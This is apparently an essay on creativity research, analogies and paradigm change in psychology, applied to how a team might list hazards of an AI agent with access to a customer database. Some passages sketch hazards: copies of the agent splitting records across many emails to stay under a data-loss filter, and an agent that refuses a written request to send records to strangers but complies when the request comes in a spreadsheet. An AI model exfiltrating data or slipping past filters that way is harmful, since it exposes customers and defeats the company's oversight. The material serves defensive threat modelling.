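Telling people not to copy an example is not very effective. In four experiments with 332 participants, Marsh and colleagues taught people invented words for familiar things and then asked them to make up more. For some participants, the words followed a hidden pattern. Every fruit, for instance, had a three-letter, one-syllable name ending in D. These participants' own words tended to follow the patterns, even though they had been explicitly told not to copy any aspect of the examples and could list the features they were supposed to avoid.

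More abstract instructions do more to reduce people's reliance on familiar examples. When Ward's group asked students to invent fruit from another planet, 66 per cent of those without special instructions relied on particular Earth fruit. The share was barely lower, at 62 per cent, among students asked to be as creative as they could, but fell to 48 per cent among those told to let their imagination run wild without feeling tied to the fruit they knew. In 2004, Ward, Patterson and Sifonis found that instructions could lead people to work from abstract information about a category, which made their inventions more original.

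Hao (2010), in *The Effects of Domain Knowledge and Instructional Manipulation on Creative Idea Generation*, combined such instructions with a test of expertise. The participants were 276 undergraduates in Shanghai studying biology, sport or social science. Hao told some to base an extraterrestrial animal on specific Earth animals, and others to think about what living things have in common, such as organs for taking in food. The rest received no advice. Raters who did not know the study's purpose then scored the animals for originality on a seven-point scale.

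| Instruction | Originality, all students | Originality, biology students | Biology students' animals with eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from specific Earth animals | 3.20 | 3.12 | 82% |
| No advice | 3.66 | 4.36 | 71% |
| Start from what living things share | 4.19 | 4.50 | 31% |

A principle allows more possibilities than an example does. "It must detect what is around it" can lead to eyes or to a skin that senses heat, whereas a remembered dog already has eyes. The biology students used such principles more often than the others when left to themselves, and they lost their advantage when Hao told them to start from specific animals. Expertise helped less overall, though. Across all three instructions, the biology students were only marginally more original than the social scientists, and the sports students were no more original than anyone else at inventing a new sport.

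In Hao's study, originality did not make ideas less useful. Raters judged the new sports that students had derived from general principles to be as playable as those based on existing sports. Nobody could rate the animals for accuracy, because no extraterrestrial animals are known. The experiments therefore support using abstraction to produce more varied ideas, but they provide no evidence that those ideas are more likely to be true.

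### Listing what an AI agent might do

None of these studies tested AI researchers or forecasters. Most participants were students, who typically produced a single drawing in one short session. People who write threat models know more about their subject, have more time and can examine real systems. They also produce lists, so a conventional first idea does little harm if they keep going. But the science fiction writers also had practice and time, as did the design engineers whom Jansson and Smith studied in 1991, and those engineers still reused features of the examples they had seen. It seems safer to assume that structured imagination also affects experts, to an unknown degree, than that knowledge of machine learning removes it.

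On that assumption, each member of a team listing hazards for the customer-database agent should write alone before seeing past incidents or anyone else's list. Marsh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups suggested ways to improve their university or reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each member had to think of ideas that nobody had mentioned, but about 20 per cent of their answers were repeats. When the researchers instead showed participants the old ideas and asked where each had come from, participants mistook old ideas for new ones far less often. The team should therefore check for duplicates separately, after everyone has finished writing.

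The instructions should describe what the agent does, not what it is like. They can replace "intelligent" with the specific ability that matters, such as finding errors in access settings faster than the company's staff do. The agent receives messages, reads records, sends email, and may run as many copies. The team can then consider these functions one at a time and in pairs. For each function or pair, they should explain how harm could occur before naming the hazard.

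Suppose the company's email filter blocks any message containing more than 100 customer records. If the AI runs as 1,000 copies and each emails 50 records in answer to a plausible request, 50,000 records leave the company and the filter blocks none of the messages. This can happen even if no copy has a motive or knows about the others. The hazard comes from combining "sends email" with "runs as many copies", and the employee comparison would be unlikely to suggest it.

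Familiar examples are more useful after the team has listed the system's functions. A dishonest employee, a past break-in and a runaway program would each add details that the list leaves out, and by then they can no longer set everyone's starting point. If the team records whether each hazard came from a function or an example, it can later see which method produced the hazards that testing confirmed.

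## Do distant analogies produce better ideas than close ones?

After a team lists what its AI agent does, it still has to choose familiar things to compare the agent with. For the agent with access to a customer database, a near analogy would be something from the same field, such as an older program that sent automatic emails. A distant analogy would be something that shares few surface features with the agent, such as an ant colony or a run on a bank.

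Many writers on creativity recommend distant sources. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, call this view the Conceptual Leap Hypothesis. It holds that creative breakthroughs come most readily from sources that share a problem's structure but few of its surface details. Its supporters often cite famous cases such as George de Mestral, who reportedly got the idea for Velcro from burdock seeds, and August Kekulé, who is supposed to have worked out the structure of benzene by picturing a snake biting its tail. Such stories are weak evidence because hardly anyone records the distant analogies that led nowhere.

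The hypothesis fits structure-mapping theory, in which an analogy depends on shared relations rather than shared appearance. A source that looks nothing like the problem can still supply a solution, probably one that people in the field haven't tried, but only to someone who thinks of that source.

### Noticing that a distant source is relevant

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour.

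Some participants first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Every road to it was mined, and a large force would set off the mines but a small one would not. The general divided his army into small groups, sent each down a different road, and had them all arrive at the same time.

Roughly 10 per cent of people found the converging-rays solution without a story. Of those who had read about the general, about 30 per cent found it unprompted, and about 75 per cent did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. So most people could use the analogy, but fewer than half of them thought to use it without a hint, even though they had just read the story.

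Finding a distant source and using it are separate steps, and most design experiments test only the second, because the researchers give participants the source. An experimenter can give a hint because they already know which source is relevant, but nobody can tell a security team whether to think about ants or banks.

### Engineering students and patents

*On the Benefits and Pitfalls of Analogies for Innovative Design* (Chan, Fu and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment of this sort with 153 students, most of them mechanical engineering undergraduates. The students had to design a cheap, portable device that would collect energy from human motion for use in poor rural communities. They first worked for ten minutes without help. Most then received two patents, spent ten minutes writing down ideas the patents prompted, and worked on the problem for ten more minutes. A group of 24 received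 no patents.

The near patents described ways of generating electricity, for example from ocean waves. The distant ones described devices with other purposes, such as the escapement of a pendulum clock or a floor that isolates a building's contents from earthquakes. Half of the patents in each category were for devices the students had probably come across, and half were for less common ones.

The researchers measured novelty by how rare a solution was among all those the students had produced in the first ten minutes. If 20 of 200 solutions to one part of the problem used foot pedals, another pedal would score 1 − 20/200, or 0.9, and a solution that nobody had proposed would score 1. An idea's novelty score was the average of the scores for its parts. Two senior engineering students separately rated quality, using criteria such as cost, portability and likely energy output.

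Students who saw distant patents came up with ideas that were 0.56 standard deviations more novel than those of students who saw near ones. They also produced about one fewer idea, apparently because it took time to work out how a clock mechanism could apply to the problem. The quality of their ideas varied more, but their average and best ideas were no better.

The students who saw no patents scored between the other two groups on novelty and did not differ significantly from either. Some of the gap between those two groups may therefore be because near patents made ideas more conventional, as we would expect from the research on structured imagination. Only patents that were both distant and uncommon produced clearly more novel ideas than no patents, by 1.14 standard deviations. There were only two such patents, an accelerometer and the earthquake floor, so the result may partly depend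 on those particular devices. Still, it suggests that a distant source loses some of its value once it is familiar. People have compared AI with brains and aliens so often that another such comparison may add little.

Greater variation in quality should help anyone who can keep only the best idea. Suppose quality scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of seven ideas will average about 64. If the standard deviation rises to 15, the best of only six ideas will average about 69. The students' best ideas showed no such gain, perhaps because many ideas were too sketchy for anyone to judge whether they would work.

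### Twelve problems on a design platform

Chan, Dow and Schunn criticized earlier experiments because half an hour may be too short to turn a clock mechanism into a workable generator, and because most of the experiments had few participants and only one problem. They instead studied OpenIDEO, a website where professionals and members of the public propose solutions to social problems, such as how to manage electronic waste or make elections accessible. Contributors spend a few weeks posting "inspirations", which describe related solutions or cases. Over the following weeks, they post their own concepts and cite the inspirations they built on. A panel of experts then shortlists the most promising concepts.

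The analysis covered 707 concepts that cited at least one inspiration, spread over 12 problems. The panel had shortlisted 110 of them. The researchers measured distance with a topic model, a program that finds topics (groups of words that tend to occur together) and describes each text by its mix of them. An inspiration counted as distant if its mix differed greatly from that of the problem description. The model's scores correlated at 0.51 with people's average similarity ratings, slightly higher than the best agreement between any two raters.

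Concepts with closer sources were more likely to be shortlisted. When the average distance of a concept's sources rose by one standard deviation, its odds of reaching the shortlist fell by about a third, after the researchers allowed for the number of comments it had received and the quality of other concepts it cited. That would lower a 16 per cent chance to about 11 per cent. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 51 per cent. Concepts that relied on very distant sources did about as well as those that cited no sources.

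This study is the largest, but it tests distant analogies less directly than it seems to. The Conceptual Leap Hypothesis concerns sources that look different from a problem but share its structure. A topic model compares only vocabulary, so it gives these sources the same high distance score as sources with no bearing on the problem. For example, one of the distant inspirations for the problem of electronic waste described how people attach emotional value to relationships and objects. That might be useful, but it isn't obviously an analogy for anything. If many of the distant sources were like this, they could have lowered the average even if good distant analogies were valuable.

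The panel's choices also reflected usefulness more than originality. In a follow-up on the same platform, independent experts rated 318 concepts for novelty, impact and feasibility (Chan and Schunn, 2015, *The importance of iteration in creative conceptual combination*). Expected impact strongly predicted which concepts the panel had shortlisted, and novelty added almost no predictive power once impact and feasibility were accounted for. The advantage of close sources on OpenIDEO is therefore mostly in producing ideas that experts expect to be useful.

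### Designers and biologists at work

People at work have to find their own analogies. *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation* (Chan and Schunn, 2014) analysed just over three hours of recordings from two meetings in which a team of professionals tried to design a hand-held thermal printer for young children. The team made 144 analogies, and 84 per cent of them were distant, meaning drawn from outside printing and graphics. Almost all came from the designers' own memories, so the difficulty that Gick and Holyoak's participants had in recalling a relevant story is evidently not universal.

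Ideas that came soon after a distant analogy differed less from the previous idea than other ideas did, averaging 2.6 rather than 3.3 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (radically different). The researchers had expected distant analogies to lead to very different ideas. Two engineering students gave the ratings, judging how much each pair of ideas for the same part of the problem differed in function. For instance, when the designers were looking for a way to protect the print head, one of them thought of the flap on a video cassette, which suggested a rigid cover that opens. A garage door then suggested a cover that rolls up. Both analogies came from well outside printing, but the ideas they suggested were variations on a retractable cover.

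The odds that someone would propose a new idea were also about twice as high in stretches of conversation that contained a distant analogy, and 88 per cent higher in the stretch that followed. The first figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted only analogies that the designers used to generate ideas or find new functions for the device, which built in some connection with new ideas. The designers made too few near analogies for a comparison, and the recordings do not show whether the final product was any good. The study is useful mainly as evidence of how distant analogies work in practice, which seems to be in smaller steps than the famous stories suggest.

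The psychologist Kevin Dunbar, however, sat in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories and found that the biologists used analogies regularly, but nearly always to other biology (*How Scientists Think*, 1997). Someone with a puzzling result from one organism would compare it with a similar result from a better-understood one. The biologists rarely made comparisons with things outside biology, and when they did, it was mostly to explain a point to someone else. Chan, Dow and Schunn count Dunbar's work among the field studies that found no strong link between distant sources and creative leaps.

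The two groups probably differed because they had different sources available. Related organisms often share a mechanism through common descent, so a biologist has many close sources that are likely to have the right causal structure. A team inventing a new kind of product has few close sources, and those may be the products it wants to improve on. People who study a new AI agent are somewhere between the two. They can compare it with earlier models trained in similar ways, but those models may lack the ability that worries them.

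### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what "near" and "distant" mean. *Patent stimuli search and its influence on ideation outcomes* warns that researchers have defined the terms so inconsistently that findings from one study cannot be generalised to others. Chan and Schunn, for example, classed the video cassette as distant because it has nothing to do with printing. If they had classed it by function, it would have been very close, since its flap protects a delicate part of a device that people handle.

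The simplest way to reconcile the results is that distance makes ideas more novel but less likely to be useful. This fits the student experiment, where distant patents led to rarer ideas that were no better on average, and OpenIDEO, where a panel that cared mainly about impact preferred ideas with close sources. It does not fit *The Meaning of "Near" and "Far"* (Fu, Chan and colleagues, 2013), which, according to Chan, Dow and Schunn, found that distant sources led to ideas that were less novel and lower in quality. Fu and colleagues argued that a moderate distance is best, because the benefit rises at first and then falls as the source becomes too remote to use.

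A peak at moderate distance would explain why some researchers found distance helpful and others found it harmful. But it would also explain almost any combination of results, because the studies have no common scale for defining "moderate". The OpenIDEO analysis cannot show whether the peak exists, because it estimated a single slope and its sources probably did not include the extremely distant ones that Fu and colleagues used.

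Timing seems to matter too. In a 2008 experiment by Tseng and colleagues, distant examples had more effect on people who had already begun working on a problem than on people who had not. Those who had begun produced a wider range of functionally different ideas with distant examples than with near ones. Perhaps they knew by then what their own ideas lacked and could recognise it in a distant example. This is another reason for a team to list the agent's functions before it considers distant analogies such as ant colonies. A 2014 study by Berg examined a different question, which ingredient should form the core of an idea. People did better when they began with something very unusual and added familiar parts than when they began with the familiar. The two findings are compatible, because someone can work on a problem for an hour and still build their next idea around an unusual example.

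How well people know the source may also matter. People from outside a field often solve its problems creatively, which is surprising if distant sources are unhelpful. Chan, Dow and Schunn suggest that an expert in a distant field doesn't need to spend time learning it and can discard superficial parallels early. They point to the design firm IDEO, whose designers work in several disciplines and bring in colleagues from others. However, the three researchers knew of hardly any direct tests of this explanation. Outsiders may help for another reason, such as framing the problem differently or being less attached to existing solutions.

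If expertise is the reason, a security team that compares copies of an agent to ants should talk to someone who studies ants. Most people know that ants follow scent trails. An entomologist would also know how colonies stop following a trail that no longer leads to food, which may be more useful to a team worried about errors spreading between copies.

### Distant material and small steps

Another explanation, from Chan and Schunn's 2015 study, is that ideas from distant sources need several rounds of work before they become useful. The researchers traced each OpenIDEO concept's ancestry through its citations. For example, a proposal for recycling phones might cite an earlier proposal for a repair café, which cited one inspiration about libraries and another about hospital triage. Libraries and triage would then be indirect sources for the phone proposal. This time the researchers measured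 how far a concept's sources were from one another rather than from the problem.

Among 456 concepts, the distance between direct sources made no difference, on average, to the chance of reaching the shortlist. The estimated effect was positive for six of the twelve problems and negative for the other six. Among 522 concepts with indirect sources, the estimated chance rose with the distance between those sources, from 13 to 19 per cent for an increase of about one standard deviation.

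That is a sizeable difference, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. The result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chan and Schunn place some weight on the fact that the estimate was positive for all twelve problems. But their type of model pulls each estimate towards the overall average, so the twelve are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The data are also observational, so people who build on varied earlier work may differ in other ways from those who don't. The researchers did allow for differences between contributors, and they ruled out that indirect sources were better just because people had posted them earlier.

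In the same analysis, concepts still did better when their direct sources were close to the problem. The most successful pattern was therefore to build on nearby ideas that other people had already developed from very different sources. The designers of the children's printer did something similar on a smaller scale when they developed one kind of cover by analogy with a cassette and then a garage door. Both studies suggest that a team should not judge a distant analogy by the first idea it produces. If "ant colony" leads only to "the copies might swarm", the team should ask how ants coordinate, which part of that process the copies share, and what could go wrong with it.

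Language models can quickly suggest unusual sources for analogies, but they may suggest the same ones to everyone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to design by analogy in *Beyond Input–Output* because they are concerned that AI models make individuals more productive but make creative work more alike. Artiles and colleagues found that models asked for novel research ideas produced a fairly narrow range.

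### Creative designs and accurate predictions

These researchers measured how original, useful or numerous people's ideas were. None asked people to use an analogy to predict how an unfamiliar system would behave and then checked the predictions. The studies can therefore help a team decide where to look for hazards, but they provide no evidence about whether close or distant analogies lead to more accurate estimates of how likely those hazards are.

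An analogy that works for design may not work for prediction. The printer team could have changed the size, material or hinge of its cover until it worked, but an AI agent's behavior doesn't depend on whether the analogy was good.

Suppose the ant colony analogy leads the team to a new hazard. Ants follow one another's scent trails, and copies of the agent might likewise follow notes that other copies leave in customer records, so that one mistaken note affects thousands of emails. Few people would have thought of this by comparing the agent with an older email program, and it belongs on the list. How likely it is depends on whether the copies read one another's notes and act on them. The analogy provides no evidence about that, but the team can find out by checking the agent's permissions and running tests.

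## How have scientists replaced one picture of the mind with another?

A security team can drop the ant-colony analogy after an afternoon of tests, but an analogy is harder to give up when a whole science depends on it. For much of the twentieth century, many American psychologists treated people as organisms that learn to respond to stimuli. Their successors treated people as something like computers. This shift is a useful precedent for considering what evidence should lead someone to stop picturing an AI system as an employee or an alien.

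### Paradigms, anomalies and crises

Most accounts of such changes borrow their terms from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is the set of shared concepts, model problems and standards that guide a science for a period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn also used the word more narrowly for the model problems themselves, such as Ptolemy's calculations of planetary positions. Scientists learn how these problems were solved and solve new puzzles in the same way, which Kuhn called normal science. When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues usually blame the scientist rather than the theory.

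An anomaly is a result that the paradigm ought to explain but doesn't. Most anomalies do the paradigm little harm, and the size of an anomaly is a poor guide to its importance. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematicians had applied it wrongly. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, by a tiny 43 seconds of arc per century, and that discrepancy disappeared only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

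Kuhn thought scientists take an anomaly more seriously when it contradicts a basic assumption, when it gets in the way of something practical such as designing a calendar, or when new techniques make it harder to ignore. If they still can't explain it, they propose more and more conflicting repairs until they no longer agree on what the paradigm is, a state Kuhn called a crisis. Sometimes normal science then solves the problem, and sometimes scientists leave it for a later generation. They abandon the paradigm only if they have another to adopt. Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred astronomy in the third century BC, but the earth-centred system then had no problems that his proposal would have solved.

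Kuhn's account does not fit every science. *Revolutionary Science* objects that no crisis of the kind he describes seems to have led to the theory of evolution, the germ theory of disease or the discovery that DNA carries genetic information. *Where is Kuhn Going?* claims that his work concerned only physics, which is too strong, since he also relied on the history of chemistry. Still, psychologists who apply Kuhn's terms to their own field need to show that the terms fit.

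### What behaviourists could not explain

Behaviourists argued that psychology must study behaviour to be scientific, because mental events are not publicly observable. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recalls learning to translate his ideas into behaviourist vocabulary as a Harvard graduate student in the 1940s, calling perception "discrimination" and memory "learning".

Behaviourists also assumed that the same laws of learning held for nearly all animals. *Crossing the Rubicon* describes how psychologists switched from rats to pigeons almost without noticing, and made an exception only for human language. Findings from the 1960s challenged this assumption. In 1961, Keller and Marian Breland reported that raccoons they had trained to drop coins into a box for food began rubbing the coins together instead, although this delayed the food. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling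 gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a device clicked. Rats that were then made ill avoided the flavour, while rats that received shocks avoided the light and noise. If the laws of association were general, the rats should have learned to associate either cue with either punishment.

Miller had tried to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information to language. The theory treated text as a Markov process, in which the probability of each letter or word depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. This suited behaviourists, because each word could act as a stimulus for the next. But in "the keys to the cabinet in the hall are missing", "are" depends on "keys", and a speaker can put any number of words between them, so no fixed number of preceding words is always enough. Noam Chomsky proposed grammatical rules instead, and Miller came to accept them as hypotheses about the mental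 processes that produce speech.

### What the computer supplied and what it hid

Computers showed how a physical machine could have inner processes of this kind. Miller dates the start of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program for logic, Chomsky presented his grammar, and another group reported testing a theory of the brain on a computer with 2,048 words of memory. Miller spoke about how people get round the limits of short-term memory.

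The idea of a processing limit came from communications engineering, where a channel can carry only so much information however much arrives. Harvard University's *George Armitage Miller* describes how Miller tried to measure the mind's "channel capacity" and found that people could reliably use only about seven labels for stimuli such as sounds of different loudness. Choosing among seven equally likely labels takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information. In 1968, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin divided memory into a brief sensory register, a small short-term store and a long-term store, with procedures such as rehearsal for moving information between them.

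Comparing the mind to a computer program led to more precise experiments. In 1966, Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits, then showed them one digit and asked whether it was on the list. They took about 38 milliseconds longer to answer for each extra digit on the list, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compare the digit with each item in turn and check the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at the match, they would check only about half the list on average, so "yes" times would rise half as steeply. James Townsend later showed that a process comparing all the items at once, with limited capacity, could produce the same times. The computer analogy had helped Sternberg find a good measurement, but his results could not show that the mind worked like the computers of the day.

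The new picture also drew attention away from things that computers lacked. Ulric Neisser, who later wrote the first textbook of cognitive psychology, pointed out in 1963 that human thought develops as a person grows, begins in close association with emotion and nearly always serves several motives at once. Programs of the time had none of these features. Because a program can run on different machines, psychologists could treat the brain as hardware that they didn't need to study. Many of them also lost interest in how rewards change behaviour, which behaviourists had studied in detail. Philosophers call it "Kuhn-loss" when a new paradigm fails to explain something that the old one explained.

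### Whether it was a revolution

Many cognitive psychologists described their own history in Kuhn's terms. Lateral's *Thought patterns* quotes a declaration that "our revolution is complete". Leahey (1992), however, argued in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* that the change was rapid but continuous. Two of his tests for a revolution were that people living through it regard it as one, which he took from the historian I. Bernard Cohen, and that it be international, which he took from Roy Porter. Miller's recollections count against a revolution on both tests. He says he didn't realise at the time that he was a revolutionary, and that behaviourism flourished mainly in the United States, while Frederic Bartlett's work on memory in Cambridge went on unaffected. O'Donohue, Ferguson and Naugle (2003), in *The structure of the cognitive revolution*, compared the episode with five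 philosophers' accounts of scientific change, including Kuhn's and Karl Popper's, and found no substantive revolution on any of them.

In *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues counted citations in 332,498 articles from 1946 to 1990. They mapped authors in groups that other psychologists tended to cite together, which shows whose work the field regarded as similar. Behaviourists received only 14 to 21 per cent of citations in the late 1940s, fewer than the psychologists who worked on intelligence and personality tests. A separate cognitive group appeared by 1965. Over the next ten years its share rose from 18 to 26 per cent in maps of the 800 or so most-cited authors, while the behaviourists' share stayed at about 21 per cent. The cognitive group's gains came mostly from mental testing and psychoanalysis. The behaviourists declined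 later, to 5 to 9 per cent in most of the maps by the late 1980s.

These figures don't fit well with the story of a dominant paradigm abandoned because of results it couldn't explain. Baars is more sympathetic to that story in *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology* (1986), but he notes that behaviourism was spreading among clinical psychologists while experimental psychologists were leaving it. Citations can't show whether two theories are compatible, so a small group of experimenters may still have broken sharply with earlier ideas. Engelen and colleagues also found that cognitive psychologists seldom cited journals outside psychology, so the computer had evidently become part of their thinking without their reading much computer science.

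### The connectionist challenge

In the 1980s, connectionists proposed replacing the stored program with a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained such a network to turn English verbs into the past tense. It first got common irregular verbs right, then made childlike mistakes such as "comed", and later recovered, all without being given a rule for adding "-ed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the childlike mistakes appeared when the researchers abruptly expanded the training set from 10 verbs to 420, which does not happen to children. The network also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

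Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection in the same year. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system that combines symbols by rules has this ability automatically, whereas a network might learn one thought without the other. They concluded that connectionism could at best describe how the brain carries out symbolic processing.

Later work suggests that some of these objections applied to particular networks, so an anomaly can refute one version of a picture without refuting the picture as a whole. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2018 experiment in which networks wrongly learned to move the first "is", and a 2025 experiment in which models trained on the same data with a different objective learned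 the correct rule. They also object to using Chomsky's argument about Markov processes against modern language models, which do represent sentence structure.

*Putting down the revolt* collects recent claims of revolution by enactivists, who see thinking as part of an organism's activity in its surroundings rather than as computation. So many schools have announced a new paradigm that such an announcement is not much evidence that one has arrived.

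### Where new concepts come from

Kuhn said more about when scientists look for a new paradigm than about how they build one. In *Creating Scientific Concepts* (2008), Nancy Nersessian describes a slow process in which scientists build a model, find where it fails and correct it. Her main example is James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism in 1861 and 1862.

1. Maxwell wanted to explain why magnetic lines of force seem to pull along their length and push sideways. He imagined a fluid full of spinning vortices, which would bulge at the middle and shorten.
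2. Neighbouring vortices that spin the same way would rub against each other. Maxwell borrowed a remedy from machinery and put small "idle wheels" between them.
3. He let these wheels move from place to place and used their motion to represent electric current.
4. He then made the vortices elastic to account for static electricity. An elastic medium carries waves, and he calculated that these would travel at close to the measured speed of light.

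Maxwell did not believe that space contained idle wheels, and by 1865 he had derived his equations without them. The analogy was productive because he kept changing it to fit what he knew about electricity and magnetism, and could eventually remove the parts that had no counterpart there.

Paul Thagard's 1989 theory of explanatory coherence addresses a later stage, when scientists choose between finished hypotheses. A hypothesis gains support from the evidence it explains and from other hypotheses that help explain that evidence. It loses support if it contradicts an accepted rival or needs many extra assumptions. Thagard wrote a program, ECHO, in which each hypothesis and each piece of evidence is a unit in a network. Coherent units strengthen each other and contradictory ones weaken each other until the network settles. Given Lavoisier's case against phlogiston, the substance that burning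 things supposedly release, ECHO accepted oxygen and rejected phlogiston. The program shows how support can combine across a whole theory, but Thagard had to decide what explained what, and he took those judgements largely from Lavoisier, so the result gives little independent reason to think that Lavoisier was right.

Gerd Gigerenzer offered a less flattering explanation in *From Tools to Theories* (1991). He argued that psychologists often turn their own research tools into theories of the mind. By the mid-1950s, most of them had learned to use statistical tests that balance false alarms against misses. Wilson Tanner and John Swets then proposed that people run a similar test on noisy evidence when they try to hear a faint tone. In 1967, Harold Kelley suggested that people work out the causes of behaviour by something like the analysis of variance, another method psychologists used on their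 data. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein later made a similar argument about computers, which many psychologists accepted as a model of the mind only after using them in the laboratory.

A theory modeled on a tool can still be correct. Signal detection, the theory Tanner and Swets proposed, led experimenters to record false alarms, which many had ignored. But such a theory also tends to share the tool's limits. Statistical tests start from data already collected, and Gigerenzer noted that the theories built on them explained little about how people look for information.

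### From conditioned animals to dopamine

The idea of learning from reward, which information-processing psychologists had neglected, returned through computer science. The return began with an anomaly that Leon Kamin found in the 1960s. He taught rats that a noise meant a shock was coming, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned little about the light, though it preceded the shock every time. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this with an equation in which animals learn in proportion to their surprise. The rats already expected a shock after the noise, so they were not surprised when one followed the noise and light together.

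Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the equation in the 1980s so that a program could learn at every moment instead of once per trial. In temporal-difference learning, the program keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect from its present situation. When it moves to the next situation and receives a reward r, it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

It then adds αδ to V(now). γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the learning speed. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the errors are as follows.

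| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Meanwhile, Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at a signal that preceded the juice instead of at the juice itself, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that these responses matched the error in temporal-difference learning.

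The comparison between programs and brains succeeded because it had become an equation with measurable consequences. Nobody could have predicted a drop in firing at a particular moment from the claim that "the brain is a learning machine." The equation also predicted results that nobody had observed in these neurons. In 2001, Schultz's group repeated Kamin's design with juice and found that the neurons barely responded to the redundant signal. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived, and the rats then learned about a signal they would otherwise have ignored. Neuroscientists still argue about the theory. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine release better fitted a rival account, in which animals look back from a reward to find its cause. They could compare the two theories because both make numerical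 predictions.

### AI systems as models of people

Although an algorithm can explain dopamine, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued against using language models to explain human thought in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined engineers who could sample human behaviour freely and use any machine learning method, and who needed only a program that matched the behaviour noticeably better than chance. They proved that no efficient method can find such a program in general, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly. They concluded that any system engineers build in the near future must therefore be a "decoy", and that treating it as a model of human cognition will distort our understanding of ourselves.

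The proof supports this conclusion less than it appears to. Michael Guerzhoy objected that it covers all sorts of possible behaviour, including behaviour with no pattern a learner could exploit, while real human behaviour may have enough structure to make learning feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues also make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the proof. Two systems can produce the same output in different ways, as a sundial and a quartz watch do, so a model that predicts what people say doesn't necessarily think the way they do.

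Futrell and Mahowald largely accept that point. They want to use language models as a source of hypotheses about the brain, which linguists and neuroscientists would then have to test. This seems reasonable, and temporal-difference learning became useful in the same way.

### When to drop a picture or coin a new word

Suppose a company pictures its customer-database agent as an employee of good character. The agent muddles the calendar, an anomaly that has little to do with character. It also refuses written requests to email customer records to strangers, but sends the records when the same request appears in a spreadsheet. This second anomaly is more serious, because the company put the agent on probation believing that its good conduct would carry over to new situations.

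The security team should first check for a mistake, as Clairaut did. The software may have hidden the outside address from the agent, for example. If there was no mistake, the team needs a rival picture that makes different predictions. For instance, the agent may follow the rule only in formats that its training covered. It should then also fail when the request arrives in a calendar invitation or a code comment, provided its training left those out. If its lapses have nothing to do with format, this rival picture is wrong. If the team instead keeps adding exceptions to the old picture, so that the agent has good character except in spreadsheets and on long tasks, it is making the sort of repairs that Kuhn saw in a crisis.

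Kuhn's rule that scientists never drop a paradigm without a replacement should not govern safeguards. A researcher may sensibly keep a flawed picture because it still suggests experiments. But the company should stop relying on probation as soon as the spreadsheet result holds up when checked, even if nobody has a better theory.

Sometimes a borrowed word causes the trouble. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that terms such as "hallucination" and "introspection" have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one, and that companies can profit from the everyday meaning while defending only the technical one. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, but a language model that invents a citation isn't perceiving anything, and it produces true citations by the same process. "Introspection" is a less clear case. On one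 technical definition, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot work out from the first model's training data. Researchers can test for that under any name, but the word "introspection" encourages readers to assume an inner life that the test doesn't measure.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that we need concepts grounded in how AI systems are organised and what they can demonstrably do. It also coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a humanlike mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. The temptation is real, but we can apply the term only if we already know that the text is insufficient evidence of a mind, which is usually the point in dispute. A new term is more useful when, like "prediction error", it replaces one that led to wrong predictions and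 refers to something researchers know how to recognise and measure.

### Whether alignment research has a paradigm

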